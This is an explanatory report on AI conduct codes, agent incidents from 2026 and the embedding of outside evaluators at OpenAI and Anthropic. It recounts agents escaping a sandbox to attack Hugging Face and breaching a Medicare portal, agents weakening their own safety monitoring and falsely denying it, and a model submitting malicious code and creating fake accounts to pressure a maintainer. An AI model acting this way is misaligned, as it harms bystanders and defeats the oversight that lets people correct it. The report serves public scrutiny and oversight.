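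Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, reads like a set of rules. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around its rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it before using it to guide development from 2027.

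Rules like these are easier to check. An outsider can test whether a model accepts shutdown much more easily than whether it has weighed a patient's interests fairly. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, explanations carried over to new situations better than examples of correct behavior did, which supports Anthropic's approach as a training method. A company could use both, with a few firm rules for the most dangerous cases and reasons for everything else, but either kind of code works only if training makes the model follow it.

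Public input could make these codes more legitimate, but a thousand Americans cannot speak for users in other countries, and a popular principle may be too vague to settle a hard case. Anthropic has since consulted nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI. It published the findings in March 2026, according to its *Societal Impacts* page, and says it uses such research to change how Claude behaves. The study invited only Claude users, so it left out others whom Claude's decisions may affect, and Anthropic alone decides which answers lead to changes.

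## AI agent incidents and outside assessors, 2026

Rules for a model's conduct protect people only if the model follows them outside the lab. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic attacked organizations and individuals that had no part in the companies' work. The agents' safeguards failed, and one government did not learn of this for almost three months. By November, both companies had agreed to let outside assessors work in their offices.

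### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of two models in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet and from the rest of the company's network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models got out and attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a more capable research model that OpenAI had never released, did most of the damage.

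OpenAI noticed the unexpected behavior and investigated. According to Park (2026), in *OpenAI's Rogue Agent Hacked More Than Just Hugging Face*, the company disclosed in early August that the attack had also reached several other services, which it did not name.

The sandbox should have prevented all of this. OpenAI had switched off some other safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later concluded that the protections on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Switching off refusals makes sense in such a test, but a monitor that stops an agent when it leaves the sandbox doesn't have to affect how well the agent performs inside it.

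OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In May its agents used an internal system to communicate with one another in ways nobody had intended, and in early July agents compromised that system and caused an outage. The outage gave the company good reason to examine its agents before they reached Hugging Face.

Besides the training pauses it announced that summer, OpenAI promised tighter limits on what its research systems can reach, regular security tests, a more centralized response to incidents and more monitoring of models' written reasoning. This monitoring may not help for long if models keep getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

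### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

After the attack, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and testing and found another intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament. An internal agent that lacked a public model's usual safeguards was assigned to research medical spending. On June 18 it failed to get non-public data from one government agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

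OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, 55 days after it happened. The company told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, in a September 10 email to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff read the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on September 15, but the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until September 19.

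According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it delayed disclosure because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Richard Marles, acting prime minister at the time, had met Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

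Better monitoring might have shortened the first 55 days, but OpenAI chose to wait the other 29. Its reason for waiting is weak, because Services Australia could have started fixing the vulnerability without a complete account of the incident. If SB 53's 15-day limit for reporting incidents to California had also applied to notifying victims, counted from August 12, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by August 27. OpenAI was also partly responsible for the government's own delay, since an email to a named security official would probably have reached the right people sooner than one to a public inbox.

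### Nineteen cases and two weakened monitors

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the known cases are a tiny share of all runs. The count is a poor way to compare OpenAI with its competitors, because a developer that never searched its records would have no cases to publish.

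Four days later OpenAI described two more recent cases. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

These cases did less visible harm than the attack on Hugging Face but may matter more, because OpenAI's response to that attack depends heavily on monitoring. Earlier in October the nonprofit evaluator METR had warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior. It wanted companies to protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as they protect their most important security systems. On October 22 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and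 one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found several in Anthropic's monitoring in March.

### Claude Mythos 5 in a British test

Anthropic's most serious known incident happened in a July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI ran the test with internet access on and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking off, so the test's own limits on what the model could reach should have protected the maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. It published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

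AISI also replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked. The model attacked just as often when the researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful. Neither ignorance nor a lack of written principles is therefore a good explanation for the attacks.

Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment of the incident. Its newer models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

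### Explanations and inquiries

OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an unintended byproduct of models trying to solve their test. The company writes in its technical report that models often learn to game rewards, and that persistence, which makes an agent useful, can also make misaligned behavior worse. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, sees the same incidents as a sign that training may produce agents with goals nobody intended.

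The two explanations are compatible, but they support different remedies. If the main problem was a leaky sandbox, OpenAI can repair it. If training keeps producing agents that treat limits as obstacles, the repaired sandbox has to hold every time, against models that get better at hacking with each generation. The Mythos 5 test supports the training explanation, which is the more worrying one, because another company's model also ignored a bystander's interests to complete a task. METR's president, Chris Painter, likewise told the US Senate in September that the risks from agents followed patterns across the industry.

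California sued both OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation over the Hugging Face attack in November, asking for civil penalties and court-ordered changes. OpenAI's defense is that every major lab has identified the same problem. That is reasonable with respect to how models behave, but it does not explain why OpenAI carried on after the outage in early July. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has also opened an inquiry. Australia set up a taskforce and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

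Investigators with legal powers can demand records that a company would rather keep private, but they usually arrive after the harm. Outside testers had mostly arrived too late as well, because developers gave them a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent it runs.

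### How METR got inside Anthropic

Before the autumn of 2026, outsiders assessed a developer's safety largely on the developer's terms. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it at any point before they approved the use of their private information. A company that disliked the direction of the work could therefore have kept itself out of the report.

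Anthropic could veto a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The company did not use its veto, removed nothing and changed none of the conclusions. But the reviewers worked only from a report that Anthropic had written about itself, so they could examine only the evidence it had chosen to include.

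In September Dario Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and to let them publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12. Both companies then privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). They worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work.

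Anthropic announced its terms on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees can use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they also have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both have less access and more limited rights to publish. Hugging Face, the target of OpenAI's agents, is in early talks to become another evaluator.

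### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own agreements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each has a defined task and sees the models, data and records that OpenAI agrees it needs.

| Assessor | Task | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks across the company's work | Six people, close to Anthropic's own risk team | Its conclusions, without a veto |
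| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, plus training, test and monitoring records | Its findings, with redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; selected models and records | Two reports, with redactions |
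| Transluce at OpenAI | Check how well OpenAI's alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal activity to find problems in training | Its researchers and software, inside OpenAI | Lessons from the work, done mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the program much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Transluce agrees about its own access, which *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, though the two have not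 settled the details.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies promised to work with independent evaluators, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz says the pilots could still lead to something closer to what Altman pledged.

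The restriction on internal-only models is the most troubling term because an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed warning signs in a similar model, it could tell the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its unredacted report, but it could not tell the public.

Apollo's agreement has a different limit. If an engineer tells Apollo's team that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from a log. The rule protects readers from rumors, but OpenAI can also use it to withhold something embarrassing. However, OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim and explain how this limited its conclusions.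 *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain limits as an essential part of the agreement.

### Money and independence

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing power, equipment and workspace. METR is funded by donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, although companies give it free access to their models. In this respect, both are more independent than ordinary financial auditors, whose clients pay them. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contractor's, and he relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

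Evaluators can also be too close to a company without taking its money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff, no lasting authority and too many personal ties to the people it assesses. METR had disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI companies' staff, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those staff. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing a former partner or housemate.

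Gyges is right about the conflict, but the remedies are limited. Few people can judge whether a frontier model's training has gone wrong, and many of them have worked or lived alongside people at the leading labs. Excluding everyone with such ties would make the assessors more independent, but they could miss more problems. Developers and evaluators could at least publish who has ties to whom and keep the people with the closest ties off the assessment team.

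### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The two are similar in where they work and what they can see, but much less similar in what happens when the company disagrees with them.

American bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, and the bank cannot make them leave. Their agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice and fine it if it refuses. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, and neither company's published terms give an assessor the power to stop a training run or a release. If METR's team learned that a model in training was tampering with its monitors, and Anthropic's managers decided to continue training it, the team could argue with them and eventually publish a warning, perhaps without the evidence that would make it convincing.

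OpenAI's assessors have narrower access but may have a better way to get a dangerous project stopped. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if that is not enough. The committee would have to agree with Transluce, but it can halt a release without relying on the goodwill of the managers whose decision is in question.

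METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can tell the public what it concluded, while US law keeps examiners' reports on individual banks confidential. Legal power also does not guarantee action. The Federal Reserve's own review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that the Fed's supervisors had identified problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

### What Anthropic redacted

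The first test of Anthropic's new terms came on November 5, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

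The public still learned something through METR's access that it would not otherwise have learned. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the published version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the confidential version, it gave a central estimate just under a factor of two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher, although it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the confidential version that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

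At that speed, a 12-month project takes 6.1 months, compared with six months at a factor of exactly two. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's estimate but gave readers the wrong impression, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

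The redactions are harder to judge. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could well help a careless rival catch up, which the race model gives reason to worry about. But as a source told Reuters, companies' trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers who cannot see it have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might have disagreed.

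### Why "Pacing the Frontier" depends on rivals

Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators was part of a larger plan. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he called on the industry to slow down. Under the plan, every frontier developer would admit outside evaluators, who would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished products. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

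Anthropic committed to that step on its own, but its prospectus makes most of the rest depend on what rivals do. A developer can admit six evaluators without falling far behind, but if it slows its research while others don't, it may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. Anthropic made the same argument in February when it withdrew its promise to pause. It now also has public investors and long-term spending commitments based on the assumption that it will keep growing.

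Outside evaluators could make a joint slowdown easier to trust. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each agree to spend three extra months testing their next model. Each would fear that the other was still training in secret. If METR had people inside both companies, it could confirm that both had kept the agreement without revealing how either trains its models. METR already has agreements with both companies, but its work at OpenAI is limited to particular assessments, which do not cover how fast the company as a whole is moving.

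The companies' fear of leaks could hinder comparisons between labs. Reuters reported that they had discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder for one person to compare the two. METR could use separate teams and combine only their conclusions, but if each company could redact evidence about its own speed, the other would still have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence.

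Developers have also discussed an industry safety body. It could choose assessors and pay them from a common fund, so that no company picked its own, and set minimum terms for access and publication. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has already published a standard for operating conditions, which Transluce will use to document the terms of its work at OpenAI.

The example of the nuclear industry's inspection institute, which Askell and colleagues studied, suggests that a body like this can work when a government regulator backs it. An AI version without that backing could publish a bad report on a member, but the member could leave. If the fastest company left, the others would have a strong reason to follow.
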